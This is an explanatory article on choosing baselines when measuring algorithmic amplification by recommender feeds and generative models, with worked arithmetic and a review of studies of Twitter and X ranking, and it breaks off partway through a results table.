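# Choosing the Baseline When Claiming That an AI System Amplifies Something

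## What a claim of amplification compares

Algorithmic amplification is the extra exposure that a computer system gives to some kind of content. The term comes mostly from research on recommenders, the software that selects and orders items on a social media feed, a video site or a film service. Researchers also apply it to language models and image generators when a model's output is more skewed than its training data. "Extra" means more than some alternative, called the baseline, would have given. The baseline might be a chronological feed, a random selection from the catalogue, a list of popular items, or the user's viewing history.

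The choice of baseline can change the sign of a result as well as its size. Suppose 15% of the items in a user's feed on a video service carry a warning for sensitive content. The amplification is that 15% divided by the share of sensitive items in a baseline, minus 1.

| Baseline | Sensitive share | Ratio | Amplification | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole catalogue | 5% | 3.0 | +200% | +10 points |
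| Most popular list | 30% | 0.5 | −50% | −15 points |
| Chronological feed | 10% | 1.5 | +50% | +5 points |
| User's own history | 20% | 0.75 | −25% | −5 points |

All four figures are correct. A campaigner could accurately report that the service triples the share of sensitive videos, and the company could accurately reply that the share is a quarter lower than this user's own habits would suggest. Real studies make similar comparisons. Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*, measured film and fan fiction recommendations against each user's history, and ran random and popularity lists alongside.

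### How a recommender builds a feed

A large platform holds too many items to score each one for each user, so a recommender works by elimination. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) reconstructs the usual design from company posts, papers by platform employees and leaked documents. Automated moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A rough selection that needs little computation then cuts what remains to about 500 candidates. On some platforms these are mainly recent posts from accounts the user follows, while on others they come from anywhere. The code for X's current feed, which the company published in January 2026, mixes posts from followed accounts with posts that a model finds elsewhere on the platform, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*.

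Ranking comes next. For each candidate, a model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely this user is to like it, comment on it or share it. The recommender multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results:

score = w₁ · Pr(like) + w₂ · Pr(comment) + w₃ · Pr(share) + …

Platforms add other terms, such as a penalty for probable spam, then sort the candidates by score. Finally, they adjust the order, for instance to stop one account from filling the screen. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) describes the same four stages.

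Changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two posts even when the posts and the user stay the same. Arvind Narayanan, in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), recounts from leaked documents that Facebook once gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like and cut the reshare weight to 1.5 in 2020. Suppose a like counts 1, and a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and no chance of resharing it, but a 2% chance of liking post B and a 1% chance of resharing it. With a reshare weight of 30, B scores 0.32 and ranks above A, which scores 0.10. With a weight of 1.5, B scores 0.035 and ranks below A.

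Amplification can happen at any stage. Suppose 12% of the candidates on the invented service are sensitive, compared with 10% of the chronological feed. The choice of candidates has then raised the share by a factor of 1.2, and ranking has raised it from 12% to 15%, a factor of 1.25. Multiplying the two factors gives the 1.5 in the table. A researcher who saw only the final feed could not separate the two effects, and might attribute the whole increase to the ranking formula when part of it came from including strangers' posts.

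Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich's *The Myth of the Algorithm* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, goes further and treats "the algorithm" as the whole platform. Search, account suggestions, moderation models and hand-written business rules all affect what people see and whom they follow, and the accounts they follow in turn affect ranking.

### Exposure, reach, ratio and difference

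Exposure means that the system shows an item to a user, whether or not the user reacts. Reach is the number of different users who saw an item, or at least one item from a set. Both depend on a rule for what counts as seeing. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared the ranked feed with a holdout group, and counted a tweet as seen once half of its area had stayed on the screen for half a second.

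Exposure and reach can move in opposite directions. If a chronological feed shows one sensitive video to each of 100 users, exposure is 100 and reach is 100. If a ranked feed shows four such videos to each of 50 users and none to the other 50, exposure doubles to 200 and reach falls by half to 50. With the same data and baseline, a study would report amplification of +100% if it measured exposure and −50% if it measured reach.

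The amplification ratio is the rate or reach under the system divided by that under the baseline. Most researchers subtract 1 from the ratio, so 0% means no difference and +100% means twice as much. The difference is the rate or reach under the system minus that under the baseline, in percentage points when the quantities are shares. A rise from 5% to 15% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% both give a ratio of 3, but the first means ten more sensitive items in every hundred and the second means one more in every five hundred. You can therefore tell little from the ratio alone about how much of the content anybody sees.

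A ratio is also undefined when the baseline is zero. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), a study of X during the 2024 US election, compared how often posts from a given account appeared to left-leaning or right-leaning test accounts and to politically balanced ones. It added 1 to both averages before dividing, which keeps the result finite but makes it less accurate. This correction barely changes the figure for accounts that appear often, but it can determine the result for those that appear rarely. For example, an account that appears three times per thousand tweets in left-leaning timelines and once per thousand in balanced ones has a plain amplification of +200%, but with the added 1s, the figure is (3 + 1)/(1 + 1) − 1, or +100%.

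### Three meanings of the word

This arithmetic does not help if the speaker had no comparison in mind, as is often the case. In *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) reviewed definitions in policy papers and proposed laws, asked people what they meant by the word, and found three ideas in use.

In the counterfactual sense, a platform amplified an item if a different design would have spread it less widely. The word has this sense in the table of the invented feed. Even after someone has picked a baseline, this definition leaves other choices open. Stray and colleagues imagine a judge who has to decide whether to count people who saw a headline, clicked on it or shared it, whether a more prominent position on the page also counts, and how large an excess is enough. They give 10% more viewers than the baseline as an example of a possible threshold.

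Other people use "amplified" to mean only "shown", which Stray and colleagues call mere distribution. In that usage, the invented service amplifies all fifteen sensitive items in every hundred, whatever the user would have seen otherwise. Some definitions add that the platform promotes this content at the expense of other content, but that doesn't narrow the meaning, because a page has limited space and anything shown displaces something else.

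The remaining meaning of amplification is a lack of user control, where the platform shows people things they did not ask for, or for reasons they cannot make out. If six of the fifteen sensitive items came from accounts the user follows and nine from strangers, only the nine would count as amplified. This meaning is hard to apply because people use recommenders to avoid asking for each item. Someone who searches for "politics" and gets conspiracy theories about politicians may or may not have wanted them, and it is rarely possible to tell from the data.

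Other definitions fall between these. In *Amplification and Its Discontents*, the lawyer Daphne Keller (2021) counts as amplification any exposure beyond what a platform's basic hosting and transmission would create. This definition makes a comparison, but its baseline is vague, and it includes rumours that users pass along on WhatsApp without a recommender. Keller concedes that the concept may be fuzzy at the edges. In *Measuring and Understanding Amplification on Social Media Platforms*, Wisniak and Belli (2024) want platforms to report which creators get the most exposure relative to their follower count, which makes that count the baseline.

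In EU DisinfoLab's *Mapping Algorithmic Amplification* (2025), Oliver Marsch of AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, distinguishes two kinds of visibility. Some content becomes visible because the system follows its ordinary logic, as when divisive posts rise because people react to them. Other content becomes more visible than that logic would predict, for example because a chief executive has ordered extra visibility for their own posts. Marsch considers the second kind more relevant to study. But measuring it makes the recommender's normal behaviour the baseline, so a feed that favours divisive posts by design would show no amplification.

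Researchers now usually use the counterfactual meaning. Katzy-Reinshagen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) write in *Bridging Policy and Research under the DSA*, a report on the EU's Digital Services Act, that the choice of baseline is central to the European debate over whether platforms favour some political content, and that most definitions in that debate are relative. There is a case for leaving the baseline out when content is plainly harmful. Lum and Lazovich argue that the number of people who saw such content may matter more than whether another feed would have shown it to fewer. They suggest calling that number "algorithmic exposure", which distinguishes it from amplification.

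### Five requirements for a measure

A year after their review, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) made the counterfactual meaning more precise in *Making Amplification Measurable*. They define "relative algorithmic amplification" as the change in what users see under one algorithm compared with another, while user behaviour stays the same. Measuring it requires specifying the content, the baseline, the outcome, the time horizon, and how to separate the algorithm's effect from that of user behaviour.

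Content means a rule for deciding which items are in scope. If people did the labelling, a study should report their instructions and how often they agreed; if a classifier did it, the study should report its errors. Those errors do not cancel out when the feed is compared with the catalogue. Suppose a classifier finds every sensitive video on the invented service but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. The measured shares will then be 19.25% for the feed and 9.75% for the catalogue, where the true shares are 15% and 5%. The labelling errors alone reduce the measured amplification from +200% to +97%.

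Stray and colleagues ask researchers to say exactly which alternative they used as the baseline. They prefer impressions (exposures, in the terms above) as the outcome over engagement such as likes and shares. People have little control over which posts they see, so impressions reflect the algorithm more directly than engagement, which reflects the user.

Separating the algorithm's effect from that of users' behaviour is harder. If the ranked feed holds more sensitive videos than the chronological one, the recommender may favour them, or it may be responding to the user's clicks on them. Holding behaviour constant would separate the two, but people change their behaviour when the algorithm changes. They learn how it works, and what it shows them may alter what they like. Platforms can run experiments that randomly assign users to different algorithms. Outsiders can script the behaviour instead,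 for instance by always clicking on the third suggestion.

A newer method replaces the script with a language model. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 accounts on X, each with a written persona that a model used to decide what to like and whom to follow. The accounts' behaviour is more varied than a script would produce, and each persona stays fixed while the platform responds. These advantages don't show that the accounts behave like real users, which is what a claim about what real people see depends on.

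The time horizon is the period over which the result applies. Stray and colleagues report that users in some experiments took three to six months to adapt to a change. Producers also adapt. When Facebook reduced the visibility of sensational posts about health and politics, some publishers moved to sensational posts about crime. A trial of a few weeks will miss most of this adaptation. A longer trial runs into contamination, because users on the new algorithm keep sharing posts with users on the old one, so the baseline shifts too. Stray and colleagues think short-run effects may be all that anyone can estimate. They compare these effects to an elasticity in economics, which describes the response to a small change but does not forecast where the market will end up.

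### Why no baseline is neutral

Stray and colleagues argue that no reference point shows how far content would spread if nobody interfered, since nobody can say how many people ought to see a given item. Much public argument assumes that a feed "without an algorithm" would provide one. But Dean Eckles told the US Senate, in testimony posted by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2021), that sorting friends' posts by time, or videos by popularity, is algorithmic too.

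The chronological feed, the usual candidate for a neutral baseline, has biases of its own. An account that posts ten times a day takes up ten times as much of the feed as one that posts once. People who want a large audience will therefore flood the platform to stay at the top, as Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms* observes. A chronological feed has no defence against spam, and it can contain more material that almost breaks the platform's rules than a ranked feed, as Stray and colleagues noted in 2022. On some services, chronological order hardly makes sense. A list of every new upload to YouTube or Spotify, newest first, would be useless, and on Facebook somebody would first have to decide whether to include posts from groups or posts that friends have commented on.

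Past recommendations also affect which accounts people follow. Lum and Lazovich show this in a simulation of 100 accounts whose interests are drawn from the same distribution. In each round, every account posts, and the recommender shows each user the posts closest to that user's interests, but gives a few favoured accounts an undeserved boost. Users have a 5% chance of following each account they are shown. After 50 rounds, Lum and Lazovich divide the favoured accounts' appearances in the ranked feed by their appearances in a chronological one.

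When the boost had stayed the same size throughout, the ratio showed no amplification, however large the boost, because the favoured accounts had already gained extra followers and so filled the chronological feed too. If the earlier rounds had been fair, a large boost would have produced a ratio of about four. The size of the error means little because real users don't follow accounts at random, but the same kind of error can occur wherever people sometimes follow what a recommender shows them.

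The other baselines have the same weakness in different forms. Popularity and a user's history both depend partly on what the recommender promoted last month. If the invented service had itself raised this user's taste for sensitive videos from 5% to 20%, measuring against history would still give −25%. A random draw from the catalogue avoids this feedback but depends on what people upload. If someone doubled the catalogue by adding harmless videos that nobody watches, its sensitive share would fall from 5% to 2.5%, and measured amplification would rise from +200% to +500% without any change to anyone's feed.

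### Baselines for recommenders and for models

Language and image models have no chronological feed, but the same arithmetic applies to their output. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) describes bias amplification as a model's tendency to amplify the biases in its training data, which makes that data the baseline. Other baselines are possible. In an invented example, women make up 80% of the cooks that an image generator draws, 60% of the cooks in its training images and 40% of cooks in the actual workforce. The amplification is +33% relative to the training images and +100% relative to the workforce.

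Another baseline for recommenders, which the invented feed lacks, is what the user would have watched without recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, argue that earlier work suffered from lacking this baseline.

| System | Baseline | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender | Chronological feed | Recent posts from followed accounts, newest first (Huszár and colleagues) |
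| Recommender | Random selection | Items drawn from the catalogue with equal chance (Kovacs and colleagues) |
| Recommender | Popularity list | The highest-rated or most-used items, whatever the user's tastes (Kovacs and colleagues) |
| Recommender | User's history | The items this user has already chosen or rated (Kovacs and colleagues) |
| Recommender | No recommendations | What the user would have watched unaided (Hosseinmardi and colleagues) |
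| Recommender | Stated preference | A feed in the order of what users say they want to see |
| Recommender | Another version | The same platform's recommender at an earlier or later date |
| Model | Training data | The skew in the examples the model learned from (Wang and Russakovsky) |
| Model | Population figures | Real-world shares, such as the share of women in an occupation |
| Model | Human answers | What people say when they get the same question |

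## Politicians and divisive posts on Twitter

When Twitter started ranking its home feed in 2016, it left a random 1% of its users on the old chronological feed. Huszár and colleagues, most of whom worked for the company, later used this holdout group to test whether ranking helped some politicians and news sources more than others. Three further studies use data from early 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, to examine angry, partisan and toxic posts and the accounts that gained from ranking. The company has since become X and replaced the ranking systems that all four studies examined, so the results describe Twitter in 2020 and early 2023.

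### The holdout experiment

Twitter assigned users to the experiment at random, either at its start or when they opened an account, and the assignment was permanent. Besides the 1% in the holdout group, it selected another 4% who had the ranked feed like everybody else. In mid-2020 the two groups together had about 9.3 million daily users, nearly 2 million of them in the holdout group. Unlike the chronological feed, the ranked feed showed older tweets and some from strangers, often because somebody the user followed had liked them.

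The two groups were not completely separate. People in the ranked group could temporarily switch to chronological order on their phones and still counted as ranked-feed users. Twitter also still personalised trends, search results, notifications and suggestions of accounts to follow for holdout users, so Huszár and colleagues point out that it would be incorrect to say this group received no algorithmic recommendations. The experiment compares two versions of the home feed on a platform that also made recommendations elsewhere.

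Huszár and colleagues measured the daily reach of a set of tweets, such as everything that a party's politicians posted, in each group. Since the ranked group is four times the size of the holdout group, the formula is

amplification = ((R + 1) / (4H + 4) − 1) × 100%

where R is the number of viewers in the ranked group and H the number in the holdout group. If 1,000 holdout users and 4,000 ranked-feed users see a party's tweets, amplification is practically 0%. If 10,680 ranked-feed users see them, it is 10,681/4,004 − 1, or +167%.

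The added 1 and 4 work like the correction in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, and they lower the figures for accounts that few people saw. An account with 10 holdout viewers and 40 ranked-feed viewers should get 0% but gets −7%, and an account that nobody saw in either group gets −75%.

### Parties and individual politicians

Huszár and colleagues found 3,634 accounts belonging to national legislators in Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. They counted how many people in each legislator's own country saw the legislator's original tweets, replies and quote tweets between 1 April and 15 August 2020. Every party reached more people through the ranked feed than through the chronological one. For some parties, amplification exceeded 200%.

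In six countries, the largest mainstream party of the right had higher amplification than its counterpart on the left. In Germany, the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The gap was widest in Canada (43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives) and the United Kingdom (112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives). Leaving out prime ministers, other senior ministers and leading opposition figures in these two countries did not change the pattern. Holding office did not explain it either, since the Conservatives governed in Britain but were in opposition in Canada.

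The ranked feed multiplied the Canadian Liberals' reach by 1.43 and the Conservatives' by 2.67, so ranking increased the Conservatives' reach relative to the Liberals' by 87%. These ratios leave out how many people each party reached to begin with, so they don't show whether more Canadians saw Conservative tweets than Liberal ones.

The party difference disappeared when Huszár and colleagues calculated amplification separately for each politician in the United States, Britain and Canada. Within the same party, individual politicians' amplification ranged from below 0% up to 400%. The researchers ran a permutation test, shuffling the party labels many times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce, and found no significant link between a politician's party and their amplification.

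Both results can be true because politicians in a party share some of their audience. Suppose two hypothetical parties have three politicians each, and the user groups are of equal size. In the chronological feed, the three politicians in each party all reach the same 100 users. In the ranked feed, each politician reaches those 100 users and 100 new ones. Party A's politicians all gain the same 100 users, while party B's politicians each gain a different 100.

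| | Chronological reach | Ranked reach | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each politician, either party | 100 | 200 | +100% |
| Party A as a group | 100 | 200 | +100% |
| Party B as a group | 100 | 400 | +300% |

Comparing individuals shows no difference between the parties, but comparing groups shows that ranking expanded party B's audience three times as much. One measure can even rise while the other falls. If a party's three politicians reach three separate sets of 100 users in the chronological feed, but all reach the same 200 users in the ranked one, each politician's reach doubles while the party's falls by 33%, from 300 to 200. This could happen if ranking showed political tweets mainly to the people most interested in politics.

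The combined reach of two accounts is at most the sum of their separate reaches, and equals that sum only if no user sees both. Group amplification is a ratio of two such combined reaches, so nobody can calculate it from the individual figures. Which measure to use depends on the question. Individual amplification is the one to check for someone who suspects that the ranking system gives politicians an advantage because of their party, and no such pattern was detectable in 2020. Group amplification is more relevant to how many voters hear from each party, and the right did better on that measure.

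When Twitter published the study in 2021, it said the results established what was happening but not why. It added that "all algorithms amplify", and that amplification becomes a problem when it results from how the algorithm is built rather than how people interact with it. These two causes are hard to separate in a model that learns from people's interactions. If right-wing politicians wrote tweets that attracted more replies, a model trained to predict replies would favour those tweets without using party affiliation. Huszár and colleagues suggest that differences in how parties use Twitter may explain their result, but they did not test this.

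### News sources and the political extremes

Legislators write only a small part of the political content on Twitter, so Huszár and colleagues also studied tweets from any user that linked to articles from American news outlets. No official record lists newspapers' political leanings, so they used ratings from AllSides and Ad Fontes Media, which place outlets on a scale from left to right. About 100 million tweets linked to outlets rated by AllSides, and 89 million to outlets rated by Ad Fontes.

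With the AllSides ratings, the ranked feed amplified partisan outlets more than those in the centre. It amplified the partisan left by 12% and the partisan right slightly more. With the Ad Fontes ratings, it amplified the partisan left by 10.5%, which was low compared with the other categories. Those differed little from each other, except that neutral outlets were amplified less. The two organisations largely agree about the right but not about the left, where Ad Fontes tends to give more neutral ratings. For instance, AllSides rates news articles from the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* as "lean left", while Ad Fontes rates them as neutral. The choice of ratings therefore changes the result even when the feeds and the baseline stay the same.

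The figures for news are much lower than those for parties, but this doesn't necessarily mean that ranking favoured politicians over journalists, because reach can't exceed 100% of users. If links to some category of outlets already reached 60% of holdout users each day, the ranked feed could raise that to at most 100%, an amplification of +67%. A party whose tweets reached 5% of holdout users could in principle get +1,900%. Comparing groups with very different audiences is therefore risky, and it's safer to report the baseline reach next to the ratio.

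Huszár and colleagues also tested the common belief that ranking by engagement favours the extremes. Several of the countries had far-left or far-right parties with a substantial number of legislators, including Vox in Spain, Die Linke and the AfD in Germany, and La France insoumise and the Rassemblement National in France. These parties were generally amplified less than mainstream parties in the same country. This is evidence against a simple form of the belief, but the researchers classified elected politicians by party, which doesn't determine whether a particular tweet is hostile. Testing whether the feed favoured hostile posts would require labels for the tweets themselves.

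### Contact between the two groups

A randomised experiment normally assumes that what happens to one person does not depend on which group other people are in. The contamination that Stray and colleagues describe breaks this assumption, because holdout users follow people who have the ranked feed. Suppose that, without any contact between the groups, a politician's tweets would reach 100 of every 10,000 holdout users and 200 of every 10,000 ranked-feed users. The true amplification is +100%. If retweets by ranked-feed users then reach another 25 of every 10,000 holdout users, the measured amplification drops to 200/125 − 1, or +60%.

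Huszár and colleagues expect that contact made the two groups more alike, and that their figures are therefore probably too low. They decided against a statistical correction because none would guarantee an unbiased estimate in such a complicated system. Their expectation is reasonable for each party alone, but the size of the error may differ between parties. If another party's supporters retweet more, and this raises the number of holdout users who see its politicians' tweets from 100 to 160, the same true amplification of +100% will be measured as 200/160 − 1, or +25%. Contact could therefore create an apparent gap between parties that ranking amplified equally, or hide a real gap.

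Contact between the two groups also limits what the baseline represents. The holdout group shows what one person would see with a chronological feed while almost everyone around them has a ranked one. If all of Twitter had gone back to chronological order, people would have retweeted different things, and politicians might have written differently. Earlier ranking also affects which accounts people follow, which changes what a chronological feed contains. The ranking system kept changing during the experiment, partly because Twitter used the differences between the two groups to improve it.

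### Anger, partisanship and hostility

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, labelled individual tweets without access to Twitter's internal data. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets of each user's ranked feed while covering the screen so that the user could not read them. At the same moment, the researchers requested the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that the user followed. Some users took part more than once, which gave 1,730 pairs of feeds. Comparing two feeds from the same person avoids much of the problem with groups.

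The participants then read all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. For each one, they judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy its author was, how it made them feel, and whether it was about politics. If it was, they also rated how far it leaned left or right and said whether it expressed hostility to people on the other side. The researchers call this hostility out-group animosity.

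The researchers report effects in standard deviations (SD), based on how much participants' chronological feeds differed from one another. Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger (0.47 SD), partisanship (0.24 SD) and out-group animosity (0.24 SD) than those in the chronological feed. Among political tweets alone, the increase in anger was 0.75 SD. After reading tweets from the ranked feed, people felt worse about the other side (−0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (+0.08 SD). The overall pattern was the same when GPT-4, a language model, labeled the tweets instead.

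These effects are easier to judge as shares. About 26% of tweets in the ranked feed expressed at least slight anger, compared with 18% in the chronological one. For out-group animosity, the shares were 11.6% and 8.5%. That is an amplification of 36%, but it amounts to only three more hostile tweets in every hundred, or about one more for every three feeds of ten tweets.

The ranked feed did not reduce participants' exposure to political tweets from the other side. Among left-leaning participants, the share of political tweets that leaned right doubled from 8% to 16%. Among right-leaning participants, the share that leaned left was 21% in both feeds.

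The sample was younger than American Twitter users in general and more likely to support the Democrats, and everyone in it used a desktop browser. The two feeds also differed in the age and sources of their tweets. According to the supplement by Milli and colleagues, the median tweet was an hour and a half old in the chronological feed and about fifteen hours old in the ranked feed. Reuters, the *New York Times* and other outlets that post all day made up a much larger share of the chronological feed. Part of the contrast between the feeds is therefore between recent news headlines and older, popular tweets.

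### Stated preference as a second baseline

A chronological feed controls for which accounts people choose to follow, but not for which of those accounts' posts they like best. Someone may follow a commentator who is furious on some days and dull on others, and prefer the furious posts. Ranking would then amplify anger relative to the chronological feed while showing this person the posts they would have picked themselves. Milli and colleagues wanted to distinguish this possibility from one in which the system exploits reactions that people would rather not have.

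The researchers also asked participants whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one they rated. Participants valued the ranked feed slightly more than the chronological one overall (+0.06 SD), but they valued its political tweets less (−0.18 SD). They did not want 22% of the political tweets in the ranked feed, compared with 16% of those in the chronological feed. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so time spent was a poor guide to what users said they wanted, at least for political tweets.

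Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third feed for each participant. They pooled the roughly twenty tweets from the other two feeds, scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted tweets like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent and −1 if the participant did not want them, and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. This stated-preference feed can also serve as a baseline, and dividing the average ratings shows how the choice of baseline affects the result.

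| | Chronological feed | Stated-preference feed | Ranked feed | Amplification over chronological | Amplification over stated preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger (0 to 4) | 0.352 | 0.402 | 0.545 | +55% | +36% |
| Partisanship (0 to 2) | 0.151 | 0.163 | 0.202 | +34% | +24% |
| Tweets with out-group animosity | 8.5% | 9.3% | 11.6% | +36% | +25% |

The ranked feed amplifies all three relative to either baseline, but by less relative to what people say they want. This is fair evidence that users' considered wishes do not fully explain the anger in the ranked feed.

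The stated-preference feed is 0.11 SD angrier than the chronological feed in the table, but this does not show that people want more anger than a chronological feed gives them, because half of the pool they chose from came from the ranked feed. Ten tweets drawn at random from the pool would have had an average anger of about 0.45, halfway between the two original feeds. The participants' choices averaged 0.40, so they chose less anger than chance would have. The remaining excess over the chronological feed may come entirely from the tweets that the ranking system had put in the pool.

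The stated-preference feed mostly removed hostility to the reader's own side, since people objected to insults aimed at them but tolerated those aimed at their opponents. Attacks on the opposing side made up about 34% of political tweets in the ranked feed and 33% in the stated-preference feed. The stated-preference feed also had a larger share of political tweets from the reader's side, and a smaller share from the other side, than either of the other feeds. A platform that adopted this ranking might show users less hostility overall but more content that agrees with them.

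One variant took half a point off any tweet with out-group animosity. A hostile tweet that the reader wanted still scored 0.5, above any tweet they were indifferent to, so the penalty only broke ties. The penalty cut the share of political tweets attacking the reader's opponents to 17%, and participants valued the resulting feed as highly as before.

The tie-breaker could have such a large effect because there were so many ties. Participants said yes to nearly two thirds of the tweets, so an average pool contained slightly more wanted tweets than the feed had places, and chance decided which of them got in. Re-ranking about twenty tweets by answers on a three-point scale is a very coarse simulation of a feed built on stated preference, since a real platform would choose from hundreds of candidates. Milli and colleagues note that people might have welcomed civil posts from the other side if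 the pool had offered more of them. The comparison therefore supports the claim that the ranked feed departed from users' wishes, but it shows little about what a platform that followed those wishes would look like.

### Everything that followed accounts post

The ten newest tweets depend on when a user opens Twitter. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, avoided this by using a larger baseline, the tweets that a user's followed accounts had published over about two weeks. They left out accounts that too few participants followed. French volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded what appeared on their screens. The researchers then divided a given type of tweet's share of the tweets on screen by its share of the baseline.

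A language classifier labelled about 2.2% of the published tweets as toxic, meaning that they contained insults, threats or obscenities. The share of toxic tweets on the volunteers' screens was 49% higher, or roughly 3.3%. Two studies that differed in countries, labels and baselines therefore both found that Twitter's ranking in early 2023 favoured hostile posts, though neither found that such posts filled the feed.

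The political results were less uniform. For participants on the left or centre-left, the ranked feed amplified followed accounts with similar views by 21%. For those on the centre-right, it reduced tweets from like-minded accounts by 24% and amplified accounts further to the right by 88%. The centre-right group had only 33 people, and the interval around the 88% figure runs from 31% to 168%. Still, a single average for "right-wing content" would have hidden the difference between the two groups.

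This baseline is also incomplete because it has no comparison for tweets from accounts the volunteers did not follow, which made up about 37% of the tweets on their screens. Bouchaud and colleagues left these tweets out of the amplification figures and reported them separately. Far-right tweets were between 1.9 and 4.2 times as common among them as among tweets from followed accounts, depending on the participants' politics. An amplification figure restricted to followed accounts leaves out this difference.

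### Why right-leaning accounts gained

Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2026), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King’s Court*, reanalyzed the feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected, counting accounts, whereas the original study had rated tweets. Because the sample leaned left, they matched each of the 188 right-leaning participants with a similar left-leaning one. They classified an account as left-leaning or right-leaning by which of these 376 participants followed it, then measured how many more or fewer of them saw it in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

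Right-leaning accounts gained exposure and left-leaning ones lost it, as in the 2020 party totals. In the full sample, Democrats saw about twice as many right-leaning accounts in the ranked feed as expected from the accounts they followed, and Republicans saw 13% more. A few accounts also received a much larger share of attention. Musk's account reached 94 of the 376 participants in the chronological feed and 179 in the ranked one.

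The researchers then used a regression on 2,667 accounts to find what else the winning accounts had in common. A regression estimates the contribution of each characteristic while holding the others constant. Accounts gained visibility if they posted more tweets that a language model had labelled as agitating, meaning that they stirred up conflict, and if Musk had replied to them or retweeted them. Accounts officially verified as businesses or government bodies lost visibility. With these characteristics in the regression, right-leaning accounts no longer differed in visibility from politically neutral ones.

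Efstratiou and colleagues conclude that right-leaning accounts benefited from behaviour that the system rewarded, and not necessarily from their politics. The regression only partly supports this, because left-leaning accounts still lost visibility compared with neutral ones after all the adjustments. The agitation labels are also uncertain, since one researcher checked them on 200 tweets and found only moderate agreement.

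Musk's attention was also related to politics, which makes adjusting for it more difficult to interpret. He had interacted with 99 of the right-leaning accounts and 28 of the left-leaning ones, whereas an even spread would have given 48 and 55. If his replies made an account more visible, they were one of the ways in which right-leaning accounts gained. Holding them constant removes from the estimate an advantage that those accounts still had in users' feeds. The adjusted result helps to answer whether the ranking formula itself responded to political leaning. The unadjusted gain is the relevant measure of whose posts reached more people on Twitter in February 2023.

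## X's chronological feed and the accounts users follow

A comparison with the chronological feed shows what ranking adds today, but leaves out any followers an account gained through earlier ranking. In Lum and Lazovich's simulation, this omission could hide the whole effect, and an experiment on X has since found signs of the same process among real users.

### A simulation with a known answer

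In each round, Lum and Lazovich have each of the 100 accounts post a number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The number represents the account's interests at that moment. The closer two accounts' numbers are, the more relevant their posts are to each other.

For each user, the recommender sorts the posts from the lowest to the highest value of

distance − b · I

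and shows the first few. I is 1 for a small group of favoured accounts and 0 for the rest, and b is the size of the boost. Suppose b is 1 and a user's number is 0. An ordinary account's post of 0.3 gets a value of 0.3. A favoured account's post of 1.2 gets 0.2 and ranks higher, although it is much less relevant. A boost of 1 is large, because two numbers drawn at random from this distribution are 1.13 apart on average.

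Users follow a displayed account with probability 0.05 each time they see it, so an account that appears in someone's feed in all 50 rounds has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of being followed by that user, while one that appears in ten rounds has a 40% chance. Lum and Lazovich then measure the favoured accounts' amplification ratio over the next five rounds.

| Boost in the first 50 rounds | Boost in the next five | Measured ratio |
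|---|---|---|
| None | Large | About 4 |
| Same as later | Any size | About 1 |
| 1 | Small | Below 1 |
| 1 | Very large | Barely above 1 |

The first row gives the true figure, since nothing has distorted the follow network. The third row is the most misleading, because it makes accounts that still get a small boost look disadvantaged.

A rough calculation explains these results. Suppose 10 of the 100 accounts are favoured, and a boost gives them 40% of the places in ranked feeds. If the platform ranked all accounts by the same rule until now, the favoured accounts have about 10% of all follows and fill 10% of the chronological feed, so the ratio of their ranked share to their chronological share is 4. If they have always had the boost, they have about 40% of the follows and the ratio is 1. If the platform then removes the boost, their share of the ranked feed falls to 10% and the ratio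 falls to 0.25. An auditor would report amplification of −75%, even though the feed now ranks all accounts by the same rule.

Lum and Lazovich made the accounts identical so that equal exposure would be an uncontroversial baseline. Real platforms have no uncontroversial baseline, since some accounts have more followers because people like their posts.

For concerns about fairness between groups, Lum and Lazovich suggest dropping the baseline. A platform could directly measure how unequally it distributes exposure, and also track user satisfaction so that it does not equalise exposure by showing people posts they dislike. This avoids the problem of an inherited follow network, but it does not measure how much the ranking system contributed to the inequality.

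### Switching the algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested what happens when people start or stop using the ranked feed. They worked without X's cooperation, since in 2023 anyone could choose between the ranked "For you" tab and the chronological "Following" tab. The polling company YouGov recruited American users, and the researchers paid them to stay on a randomly chosen tab for about seven weeks that summer. Of these users, 4,965 completed the final survey.

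At the start, 76% of participants were using the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% were using the chronological one. The design therefore contains two experiments, one among the 3,759 people who started with the ranked feed and one among the 1,206 who started with the chronological feed. Each compares people who switched to the other feed with people who stayed.

| Outcome | Switching ranking on | Switching ranking off |
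|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD |
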